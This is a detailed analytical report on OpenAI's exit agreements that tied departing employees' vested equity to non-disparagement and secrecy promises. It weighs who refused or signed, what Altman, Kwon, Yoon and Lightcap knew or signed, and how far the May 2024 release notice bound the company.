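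Both statements could be true. OpenAI did not say how many people had refused or when, and its use of the plural might refer only to Kokotajlo and the man who sought legal advice before declining. Vox's account does not make clear which of the two refused first. If many former employees had refused in earlier years and kept their units, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to say so, because it would have shown that the threat was empty.

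Anyone who had refused the release was free to talk about it, so the lack of earlier stories is evidence that refusals were rare. The evidence is weak, because a person who refused and still held units might have kept quiet in the hope of selling them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, also declined to sign after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to his account, as retold in *OpenAI #8*, he was about to reach his first vesting date, and OpenAI offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed. Because he had not yet earned that equity, the offer was closer to an ordinary severance deal, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose units that had already vested.

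Several other former employees were not bound by the terms, though not necessarily because they refused to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger as free of the agreement but does not establish whether they declined it or never received it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, never received one, according to Piper. Chris Painter said he had never owned OpenAI equity.

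Kokotajlo was the first person known to have refused publicly to sign with vested units at stake, and he may well have been the first to refuse at all.

### People who signed or stayed quiet

William Saunders, a research engineer on the superalignment team, left OpenAI in February 2024. He posted about his work there on an internet forum, and when readers asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment".

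By June he was speaking much more openly. He signed an open letter about whistleblowing and told the New York Times that he had not joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens", as NZ Herald reported. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law, "do not seem in good faith".

In between, OpenAI had sent its notice to former employees. Saunders quoted a statement that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement "if you executed" it, and he assumed this covered the secrecy clause too. If so, he could discuss the exit terms and his opinion of OpenAI, but not confidential information about its work.

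Saunders refused to comment in February but spoke in June, as one would expect if the exit terms had kept him quiet. But the word "if" in OpenAI's message leaves open whether he had signed. He also had more support by June, when four other former colleagues had signed the letter by name and Lessig was advising the group. That support alone might explain why he spoke.

Hilton, who had signed to keep his units, disclosed after his release that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, he called it "highly inappropriate" for the company to issue such terms so widely, given the technology it was building.

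He was nonetheless sceptical that the agreements had silenced everyone who signed. He wrote that enforcing one would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so the agreements' main effect came from how constrained each person felt. Some former employees might have felt very constrained, while others might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She signed the release, but wrote that the financial penalties never affected her decisions. She had sold all her units in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take them back or stop her from selling.

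She thought signing had probably affected her in another way, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. A threat to sue or cancel units would have added little to that motive. OpenAI later emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause, but not the whole agreement, and she felt able to discuss having signed it.

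Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research, was not subject to the terms. She announced her resignation on 22 May, the day before OpenAI's notice to former employees. Gizmodo quoted her call for better "decision-making processes; accountability; transparency; documentation; policy enforcement" and her warning not to dismiss these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". The passages Gizmodo quoted describe areas where OpenAI fell short but don't mention a particular incident.

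Another employee resigned around the start of June and posted a message in a company-wide Slack channel. CNBC saw the message, and *OpenAI #8* reprints parts of it. The employee had been "shocked and angered" to learn from the news about the threat to vested equity. After hearing the leaders' explanations, the employee wrote, "my trust in them has been completely broken."

The employee also asked Altman how he could expect people to trust him with AGI when he had failed at "the much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. The exit terms probably contributed to the resignation, although there may have been other reasons. The message also suggests that OpenAI had kept the terms secret even from its own staff, since this employee held or expected equity and still learned about them from reporters. By June OpenAI had promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard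 paperwork, so the employee could leave with less to fear than Kokotajlo had.

### How much silence the terms explain

There is some evidence that the agreements stopped people from speaking. In May 2024 the software engineer Soumith Chintala wrote that several former OpenAI employees had confirmed the terms to him and cited them as the reason they said nothing negative about their time there. His account is second-hand, but he had no obvious stake in the dispute. Piper also said that many of the people she interviewed were afraid of Altman himself, apart from any risk to their equity.

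Some of that fear seems to have outlasted the agreements, since some former employees still wanted a lawyer weeks after OpenAI's notice. In June 2024, the news site Gazetteer SF reported that Lessig was representing 15 of them, who wanted to be free to discuss the risks of AI. Five had joined in about a week.

But former employees had other reasons to keep quiet. Barnes thought that confidentiality duties and the informal ways an AI company can punish a critic were bigger obstacles than the non-disparagement clause. It might become less willing to collaborate on research, for example, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. She added that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton similarly said that people who went on to government or safety-testing jobs would normally avoid attacking a particular company so as not to seem biased.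 He also thought that most people don't want to disparage a former employer or get involved in a public dispute.

*OpenAI #8* quotes a reply to the open letter by Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. He said that AI companies had long let their staff voice worries about AGI in public, provided they did not reveal confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit, since OpenAI's employees rarely sounded in public as if they could express views as critical as his own. Achiam was also describing current staff, so his point does not explain why OpenAI asked people to promise silence when they left.

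The open letter of 4 June 2024, published 12 days after OpenAI's notice, was an early chance to see what former employees would say after their release. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of the eleven stayed anonymous, including all four current employees. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public.

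Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) said anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was the one about Bing. According to Platformer, the letter offered a possible explanation, that the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more.

The letter mainly blamed "broad confidentiality agreements", which the May notice had left in place. Kokotajlo had never accepted the non-disparagement clause, so it can't explain why he made so few specific claims. His duty of confidentiality might explain this, or he might not have known of anything more damaging. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he had nothing to warn about at the time and had signed the letter because he thought every leading AI company should protect whistleblowers.

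The letter therefore fits Barnes' view that confidentiality was the larger obstacle to specific allegations. But it is a poor test of the exit terms as a whole, because twelve days is a short time to consult a lawyer and decide what to publish, and OpenAI had not yet promised equal access to share sales.

A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that stronger evidence would be a case where someone in a position of trust said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have known of a serious problem. It would also have to be clear that the non-disparagement clause, rather than ordinary confidentiality, had held them back. Nobody in that discussion produced such a case. Another participant objected that outsiders could hardly expect to find one, because they can't distinguish someone keeping a promise of silence from someone with no complaints.

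The effect of the secrecy clause is easier to establish than that of the ban on criticism. Hundreds of people may have signed the agreements, yet the terms stayed out of the news until 2024 and surprised at least one employee who was still at the company. The ban on criticism probably made some former employees more cautious about voicing opinions, but there is much less reason to think that it alone kept major safety facts from the public.

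### The November 2023 board crisis

Mowshowitz suggested in May 2024 that the agreements might have changed who ran OpenAI. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid but gave few details. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back after five days. Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI had held no leverage over former employees, they could have come forward with examples of the behaviour the board had complained about, and the board's decision might then have survived without destroying the company.

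Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, wondered during the crisis why so few current or former employees explained what was going on, and he attributed this to social pressure. By June 2024, he thought the exit agreements had probably been an even bigger factor, according to *OpenAI #8*.

This is plausible, because the board badly needed supporters with first-hand knowledge. But the staff who threatened to quit had not left yet, so the exit terms did not bind them. As Platformer pointed out, their equity could also be worth millions if OpenAI carried on as a fast-growing startup, and a tender offer was in progress that month. Damaging stories from former colleagues might not have outweighed that financial interest. However, Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign, so the letter may have overstated how firmly employees backed Altman.

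Events after May 2024 do not settle the argument either. Former employees openly criticised OpenAI's leadership that summer and Altman kept his job, but by then he had been back in charge for six months and had a more sympathetic board. In November 2023 the outcome was still open, and a few credible accounts might have changed minds. We can't judge whether they would have without knowing what former employees were holding back during those five days, and most of them have never said.

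## What OpenAI's leaders said they knew, and what they had signed

Sam Altman made specific claims about what he knew of the exit terms, and Vox then published an agreement he had signed. This gave the public more to check than the board's complaint about his candour in November 2023, which had offered almost nothing. His signature alone doesn't show that he lied. The documents connect three of his colleagues more closely than Altman to the treatment of departing staff.

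### The apology of 18 May

In the post, which Vox reprinted, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He admitted that the company's earlier exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", but said he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. He added that staff had already spent about a month fixing the standard paperwork.

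The admission about the provision ended any argument over whether it existed. Fortune treated it as confirmation of what Daniel Kokotajlo had been describing.

The claim about his own knowledge is harder to test because it's unclear what "this" meant. Altman may have meant that he did not know OpenAI's staff were using equity to get signatures, or that he did not know any company document allowed cancellation. Vox took the broader meaning and paraphrased him as saying, "I didn't know we had provisions that threatened equity". The rest of his sentence supports that reading because it is about the provision, but "happening" suits a practice better than a contract clause.

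The difference matters because the published document that Altman signed is the company agreement of Aestas, LLC, while other executives' names are on the exit documents.

### "Never cancelled" and "never threatened"

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's vested units is probably true, since no former employee seems to have reported a cancellation. But the claim reveals little about how the company treated people who left.

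A record of no cancellations can't show whether a company's threat to cancel vested units was serious. If a company warns 200 departing employees that they could lose their vested units, and all 200 sign the exit agreement, it can truthfully report that it has cancelled nothing, whether or not it was bluffing.

OpenAI did not deny making the threat. Altman regretted having the provision in "any documents or communication", and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for "the distress this has caused great people". The termination letter and the emails to hesitant staff contained threats in the ordinary sense, whether or not OpenAI intended to carry them out.

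Altman said twice in a short post that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. OpenAI's staff had been citing the clawback wording to people who asked for more time, but someone reading the post quickly could have concluded that the company had merely left some unfortunate wording in a form.

### When OpenAI noticed the problem

In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." According to a summary the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that May, OpenAI also said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its documents in April.

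The 2019 date is believable. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm that year, and the General Release it was using in 2024 still referred to "limited partnership agreements", although Aestas had since become a limited liability company. The phrase seems to be left over from the original structure.

The dates for the discovery are harder to reconcile. Kwon sent his message between the first Vox report on 17 May and the second on 22 May, so "~month ago" means roughly the middle or second half of April. Perhaps somebody noticed the provision in February and Kwon was counting from when work on fixing it began, which would also fit Altman's remark about the paperwork. Or the lawyers may have found it some weeks before they told Kwon.

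Neither date explains why OpenAI kept using the terms after it had noticed them. Mowshowitz, citing Kelsey Piper's reporting, wrote that a document dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, still contained this type of language. That was a week or two after the discovery on Kwon's timeline, which a slow legal department could explain, but two to three months after it on the February timeline. Redrafting a contract takes time, but OpenAI could have told its staff in a one-line email to stop mentioning equity. After Vox published, the company started notifying former employees within a week that their units were safe.

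In its later exit documents, OpenAI replaced the threat to cancel vested equity with a threat to exclude people from tender offers. Whoever made that change had presumably read the old wording and understood its purpose.

OpenAI has not said whether anyone told Altman in February, and Altman did not say when he found out. If someone did tell him then, he had known for about three months when he apologised, and his statement could be accurate only about the years before February. Otherwise, his colleagues kept a problem affecting every departing employee's pay from their chief executive for weeks.

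### Whose name is on which document

| Executive | Role | Document | Relevant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI GP, the manager of Aestas, LLC | Company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Leavers lose all their units unless they sign a general release within 60 days |
| Diane Yoon | Vice president of people at OpenAI | Termination letter, 2024 | Leavers must sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep vested units |
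| Jason Kwon | General counsel of OpenAI GP | The same termination letter | The same 60-day rule |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer of OpenAI | General Release, 2024 | Leavers keep vested units in return for promises that include secrecy and non-disparagement |

The space above Lightcap's name is blank in the published copy of the release, but Vox reported that he signed it. A release took effect only after both sides had signed, so each one needed a signature from Lightcap or someone acting for him.

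In contract law, a signature normally binds people whether or not they have read the document, so it makes them responsible for the agreement but doesn't prove they knew what it said. OpenAI required more of departing staff, who had to confirm in paragraph 9 that they had read the release and understood its consequences. If Altman signed the company agreement without reading it, he didn't meet the standard his company set for them.

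Each executive may have known that OpenAI was using equity to get departing employees to promise silence, or may have signed the documents without reading them. A third possibility is that the executive knew departing employees had to sign a release, but did not know that it contained a non-disparagement clause or that staff were pressing people to sign it.

### Altman and the company agreement

Altman signed the last published page of the Aestas, LLC agreement three times, once for the manager, once for the members listed in a schedule and once for the "existing members". Piper found the page on a Sunday night, probably the day after Altman's apology, and called it one of three "whoa" moments in the reporting. The number of signatures adds little evidence that he knew the terms, because he could have signed for all three parties in under a minute.

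There is a reasonable case that Altman didn't read the agreement closely. The release clause is on page 51, in a long section on transfers and withdrawals, and chief executives often sign documents of this length on their lawyers' advice. The agreement was also "amended and restated", which means it was a new version of an existing contract. If the clause dated from 2019, a lawyer summarising the changes for him in 2023 would have had no particular reason to mention it.

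Mowshowitz found this hard to accept, arguing that lawyers would not put such an unusual clause in a contract without consulting the client. Altman was also more involved in the company's structure than most chief executives are. An April 2026 New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported that Altman apparently invented the capped-profit design. That makes it more likely that he knew how employee equity worked in general, but it is weaker evidence that he knew what happened to someone's units 60 days after they resigned.

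Altman may have known about the release but not that former employees had to promise to stop criticising OpenAI. He could have read the whole release clause without learning about that promise.

But this explanation doesn't help him much. The release requirement and the cancellation of units are in the same sentence, so if he knew about one, he knew about the other. His apology would then be accurate only if "this" meant how OpenAI's staff were using the rule, and it would have left out that he knew about the rule itself, which most readers would have wanted to hear.

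The best argument that Altman knew about the whole practice is that he could not have believed former employees were all signing non-disparagement agreements for free. One participant in the online debate that May made this argument, which does not depend on Altman's signature. If he knew that nearly everyone signed one, and that OpenAI offered nothing new in exchange, he should have wondered why they agreed. But nobody has shown that he knew either fact. He may have assumed that OpenAI paid severance, as other employers do, or given the exit paperwork no thought.

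The signature is good evidence that Altman was responsible for the terms, as he accepted in his post, but only modest evidence that he knew about them. Gizmodo went too far in reporting that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Business Insider was more careful and wrote that Vox's story "questions" his claim.

An email from a lawyer or HR manager explaining the rule to Altman would be much stronger evidence that he knew about it, as would a record of him discussing a particular leaver's units. A briefing note from April 2023 that left out the release clause would help his case. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology that did not address the question. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted his signature. Companies often stay silent on their lawyers' advice, so this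 is not an admission, but OpenAI had a chance to give an innocent explanation and did not.

### Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap

It is much harder to believe that Kwon did not know about the release requirement. The termination letter is short, and the 60-day rule is one sentence in plain English. Kwon signed the letter as general counsel, the chief lawyer, of OpenAI GP. The letter also declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" on behalf of the entity managing the equity, which is probably why OpenAI GP had to sign it. So his signature seems to have been needed because of the equity terms. He could have missed the rule only if he signed such letters in bulk, or if staff added a stored copy of his signature.

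The letter did not mention non-disparagement, so it doesn't show whether Kwon knew about that clause. But a company's chief lawyer would normally approve a standard release, or at least know roughly what was in it. Early drafts and the legal team's emails would show whether Kwon approved this one or knew what it contained.

Kwon also didn't quite claim ignorance in his message to staff. He wrote that the team had caught the provision, which could mean that they discovered it or that they finally recognised it as a problem. The second meaning would be easier to reconcile with his signature.

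Yoon signed the same letter and ran the department that normally handles departures. No public evidence shows that Yoon was one of the representatives who wrote to employees about deadlines and equity. But one of those representatives claimed to be going "by the book", and a vice president of people would ordinarily know the company's exit procedures.

Yoon had left by the time Altman apologised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* quotes a post that put the departure about two weeks earlier and described it as not obviously related to safety. Nothing public connects the departure to the exit terms. Yoon would be an important witness on what instructions HR staff had and who gave them, but does not appear to have discussed this publicly.

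Lightcap's case is different because the release itself contained the promise not to disparage OpenAI, and its first paragraph named the employee's vested units as payment. If he read even one release properly, he knew that people were making this promise in return for units that had already vested.

Lightcap might not have known what happened to people who refused, because the 60-day rule was in the termination letter, which he did not sign. He may also have countersigned HR forms without reading them, as busy executives sometimes do. It would help to know how many he signed personally and whether he ever asked about them. The 29 April document is the most awkward for him because he signed it after OpenAI, by its own account, had noticed the problem.

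The terms were spread over three documents, and none of the four executives appears as a signatory on all three, so each could in theory have seen only part of the arrangement. This is most plausible for Altman, who signed the document least directly connected to an actual departure. It is harder to believe of Kwon than of any of the others, because his job was to understand how the contracts fitted together.

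### Todor Markov's declaration

The most direct accusation came in April 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that former staff, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, had sought permission to file a brief in the case.

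Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to rival Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in the exit agreements.

According to the news site Futurism, this accusation refers to an all-hands meeting where Altman said he had not known about the clause. Vox published the documents with his signature soon afterwards, so the meeting probably took place between 17 and 22 May 2024. In Markov's account, Altman therefore made the denial to OpenAI's own staff as well as in his post.

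The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes Markov as writing that "this course of events led me to believe" that Altman had lied. He inferred this from signatures Vox had already published and offered no new evidence that the denial was false. He does not seem to have described any conversation or message in which Altman discussed the terms before they became public.

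Whether the company agreement Altman signed contradicts him depends on exactly what he told staff at the meeting. If he said he had never heard of any rule for cancelling vested units, the agreement contradicts him because it contains one, and only a failure to read it could explain the contradiction. If he said he had not known about the non-disparagement clause, the agreement doesn't contradict him, because the published pages don't mention such a clause. For the same reason, the agreement doesn't support Futurism's statement that Altman had "signed off on" the clause that stopped people from criticising OpenAI. A recording or transcript of the meeting could show what he said.

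Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusations about Altman, but replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. The court therefore never weighed Markov's account of the meeting as part of that brief, but her refusal was not a finding that he was wrong.

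### Altman's honesty at the 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and his lawyers made Altman's honesty a central theme. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who had joined Markov's group, testified on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she was one of three witnesses that day who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

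Former board members also testified that they had fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. They fired him six months before the exit terms became public, so their testimony is at best indirect evidence of what he knew about the terms.

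Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman had a history of deceiving people in business and, according to the German broadcaster DW, confronted him with testimony from former colleagues. Altman described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

A general answer like that doesn't do much to show what Altman knew about the exit terms. It would have been more useful to ask him when he first heard of the 60-day rule and what his lawyers told him before he signed the company agreement. Musk's team spent much of its time on the 2023 firing, and no sworn answer from Altman to either question seems to have become public.

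The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The defence had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. Jurors who accepted that argument did not need to decide whether Altman was truthful, let alone what he knew about exit agreements. Musk said he would appeal.

### A similar dispute over a contract

*OpenAI #16* quotes an older story from the New Yorker profile that bears more closely on the question than most of the trial evidence. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was working at OpenAI as it closed an investment deal with Microsoft. He found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other companies. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it. Altman said he did not remember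 this.

If the story is accurate, Altman may have been denying a clause he knew about, which would make his later denial about the exit terms less trustworthy. He may equally have been about to close a major deal without knowing an important part of it, which would make it easier to believe that he signed the company agreement without taking in page 51. Amodei was describing a rival, and the argument took place years before the exit terms became public.

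The profile also reports that Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, called Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and made what seemed to be a veiled threat about her reputation. Murati had left to start her own company. Altman said he was unaware of the call, and a representative for Kushner said the account lacked full context. Mowshowitz commented that a leader would want to be unaware of a call like that.

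The same could be true of the exit terms. Altman may have had a general sense that former employees stayed quiet, and he may have preferred not to ask how OpenAI achieved it. His statement that he "did not know" would then be literally accurate but misleading. There is no public evidence that he avoided the subject, and the signatures don't show whether he did. The people who handled departures between 2019 and 2024 and decided which problems to bring to him are best placed to say.

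## The notice of May 2024 that released former employees

On 23 May 2024, five days after Sam Altman's apology, OpenAI emailed former employees that it would not cancel their vested units or hold them to their promises of silence. The notice seems to have freed nearly everyone who had signed the standard release, though it was a short email rather than a new contract. OpenAI later said it had rewritten its documents, but it does not appear to have published them.

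### What OpenAI promised

According to CNBC, which saw the notice, OpenAI began by acknowledging that departing employees "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. OpenAI had been less frank in the termination letter, where it asked only for "a release of claims agreement".

OpenAI then wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. This covered both Daniel Kokotajlo, who had not signed, and people who had signed and might later criticise the company. OpenAI also said it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. Non-solicitation terms normally stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues or taking clients.

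The General Release has no separate clause on solicitation. The closest provision is the promise in paragraph 14 not to "interfere" with OpenAI's business relationships. The notice most likely released former employees from that promise to the extent that it banned poaching, but it is unclear whether the notice also released them from any wider ban.

In a public statement the same day, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. Bloomberg reported that the company also notified current staff of the change. Quartz quoted a spokesperson as saying OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Because the promise covered only "standard" paperwork, OpenAI could still negotiate a non-disparagement clause in other cases, such as with a senior executive who wanted severance.

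### Different emails for different people

Former employees compared their messages in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording turned out to vary.

| Message | What OpenAI wrote | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The version William Saunders quoted | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | The whole release |
| Beth Barnes's email, as she described it | It would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions | Those two provisions only |
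| Email to a person who worked at OpenAI in 2017 | It "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Those two provisions only |

These differences matter because the release contained more than a ban on criticism. Someone who received the first version could reasonably conclude, as Saunders did, that the secrecy clause no longer applied either. They could even argue that OpenAI had given up the waiver of claims, leaving them free to sue over unpaid wages. OpenAI probably didn't mean to give up the waiver, since people ordinarily sign a general release to waive claims, but the quoted sentence makes no exception for it.

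Barnes's version left the rest of the release in effect, so she could formally criticise OpenAI but still had to keep the terms of the release secret. That was why the person from 2017 had asked HR for permission to speak.

### What the notice left in place

No version of the notice appears to have lifted former employees' duty to protect company information. Even if OpenAI gave up the whole release, the confidentiality promise they had made when they joined remained in force, and they could still break it by criticizing the company based on what they had seen at work.

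The notice also did not mention the company's right to buy a former employee's units at "Fair Market Value", or its control over tender offers, which Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's "ace in the hole". OpenAI changed its rules on sales in June.

Mutual agreements stayed in force too. OpenAI's statement released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

### Who fell outside the "majority"

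Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Some readers suspected that the company had quietly left out the people it most wanted to keep silent, since anyone still bound by the secrecy clause could not say so. Other explanations are more ordinary, though one of them involves some of OpenAI's best-informed potential critics.

Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, wrote in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the exception for mutual agreements covered Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Hilton's "strong guess" there was that the exception applied only to the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

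OpenAI had a reason to treat these agreements differently, since former employees might want the company to remain bound by its matching promise. But it could have released them from their promises and still kept its own. Instead, it left restrictions on people who had worked near the top of the company and probably knew more than most about its decisions.

Another group had signed before 2019, when OpenAI had no equity it could threaten to cancel. According to Piper, these people did not reliably get the email, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by writing to HR. Someone who had lost touch with OpenAI might not know to ask.

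Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Irving had no agreement to be released from, since Kokotajlo had refused to sign one and Irving had never received one. OpenAI had also told Piper that it was contacting people who had signed "a standard exit agreement", which would leave out anyone with individually negotiated terms. Bloomberg may simply have written "a majority" out of caution, because the number of exceptions was unknown.

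### Does the notice bind OpenAI?

Mowshowitz welcomed the notice but doubted that former employees could rely on it, because OpenAI had not signed a new agreement with them and they had given nothing in return for its promise. It was also unclear whether the sender had the authority to make it. OpenAI could also change its mind about a contract it "does not intend" to enforce.

Paragraph 19 of OpenAI's General Release seems to support him, because it allows changes only through "a writing signed by the Parties". Barnes cited this rule when she called the legal status of her email unclear. Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked former employees to countersign the notice.

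OpenAI arguably didn't need to change the contract to give up its own rights under it. Lawyers call this a waiver. If a lease bans dogs and the landlord writes to a tenant that she may keep hers, the lease still bans dogs, but the landlord has given up the right to complain about that one. Paragraph 19 requires both signatures for amendments, but its next sentence, on "any waiver", does not repeat that requirement.

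The lack of payment is a weaker objection to the notice than it would be if OpenAI had asked former employees to accept new burdens, because the notice only removed existing ones. California law governs OpenAI's General Release, and under section 1541 of the state's Civil Code, a written release can end an obligation "with or without new consideration".

This argument is strongest for the person from 2017, whose email said OpenAI "is releasing you", which describes something it was doing at that moment. "Does not intend to enforce" describes a plan, which OpenAI could change. So the clearest legal language went to someone who had never held units, while people with millions of dollars at stake may have received the vaguer wording.

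Former employees have a second protection, called reliance. A court can hold one side to a clear promise if the other side reasonably acted on it and breaking it would be unjust. Suppose the engineer signed the release in 2023, received the notice in May 2024 and published a critical post in July. If OpenAI then demanded the engineer's $1.25 million in units because of the post, the engineer could reply that they had published it only because OpenAI had said it would not enforce the ban.

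Reliance on the notice would also help someone who had not yet signed. An engineer who left on 1 May 2024 had until 30 June to return a release. If they read the notice, decided not to sign and let the deadline pass, OpenAI would find it very hard to justify cancelling their vested equity in July.

Protection for future criticism is less certain. A party that has only said it won't enforce a continuing duty can sometimes revive the duty by giving fair warning. In theory, OpenAI could have announced in 2025 that it would enforce the old promises from then on. The engineer's July post would still have been protected, but later posts might not have been. A true release would prevent this because it ends the promises themselves.

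The notice promised that OpenAI would not cancel the units, but the power to cancel them belonged to Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's management controlled both companies, so an arbitrator would probably have rejected the argument that Aestas was free to ignore OpenAI's promise. Still, an amendment to the Aestas agreement would have protected former employees much better than an email.

Mowshowitz's point about authority is much weaker now than it was in May 2024. Jason Kwon publicly apologised on the day of the notice, and he and Altman later confirmed the release in statements to senators and the public. OpenAI could hardly claim now that an HR employee sent the emails without permission.

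These arguments give former employees a good defence, though no court seems to have tested it. Mowshowitz was right that a signed release would have been safer. OpenAI could have sent everyone a one-page document that permanently ended the promises, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason not to. In practice, the embarrassment a lawsuit would have caused OpenAI probably protected former employees more than their legal defence did. Barnes thought it would be "totally against OpenAI's interests" to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety, whatever the documents allowed.

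### Who has confirmed being free

Hilton, Barnes and another former employee, Andrew Carr, publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. On 30 May 2024, a week after the notice, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* presented an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed exit agreements. Only five people, about 1% of that estimate, had publicly reported their release.

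The post took its name from the "warrant canary". American authorities sometimes demand customer data from a company and forbid it to reveal the demand. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such an order and remove it if one arrives, so that readers can infer from its absence that the company has received an order.

The version for OpenAI differed slightly because it did not require anyone to have made a statement in advance. Former employees who were free could say so on a public list. If two members of a team announced their release and a third did not, the third person's silence would be more noticeable.

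The post focused especially on people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. An early version counted at least 12 former employees in AI policy and six in safety evaluation. It named the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart among those who might have signed. Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot came off the list of people in such jobs after reporting that they had not signed, and Barnes came off after reporting her release.

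Most people on the list stayed silent, which, according to the post, suggested that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Piper disagreed. All of the roughly half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the notice later told her that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, even though she had given people a way to contact her anonymously.

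Piper's group is small but still informative. If OpenAI had secretly left out half of all signers, the chance that six randomly chosen signers were all released would be one in 64. People who talk to a journalist aren't a random sample, but many of them were presumably critical of the company, so OpenAI would have had more reason to exclude them than the average former employee.

The same evidence can't rule out a few exceptions. If OpenAI had left out one person in ten, there would still be a 53% chance that all six of Piper's contacts had received a release. The list's main author replied to Piper that this was the real worry, since a few prominent people could matter more than hundreds of others. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone named in the post who had ever been subject to the terms, but she did not know which of them had signed.

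Hilton said released former employees might stay silent because they were generally reluctant to join a public dispute, some legal ambiguity remained, OpenAI still had other ways to retaliate, or they were taking time to decide what to say.

Under the secrecy clause, a person whom OpenAI had not released could not safely say so, and a released person who received the narrower email might have been afraid to mention that there had been anything to release. Because there were so many possible reasons for silence, the 1% figure is very weak evidence of how many people OpenAI had released. Piper's private conversations are much better evidence, and they suggest that OpenAI released many people.

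### The questions from Congress

In a letter of 1 July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged, among other things, that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that OpenAI made them waive rewards meant for whistleblowers.

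The published General Release only partly matches the complaint. Paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's consent for disclosures, but paragraph 5 let employees give information to federal agencies. The complaint may have been based on other agreements, and no outcome from the SEC seems to have become public.

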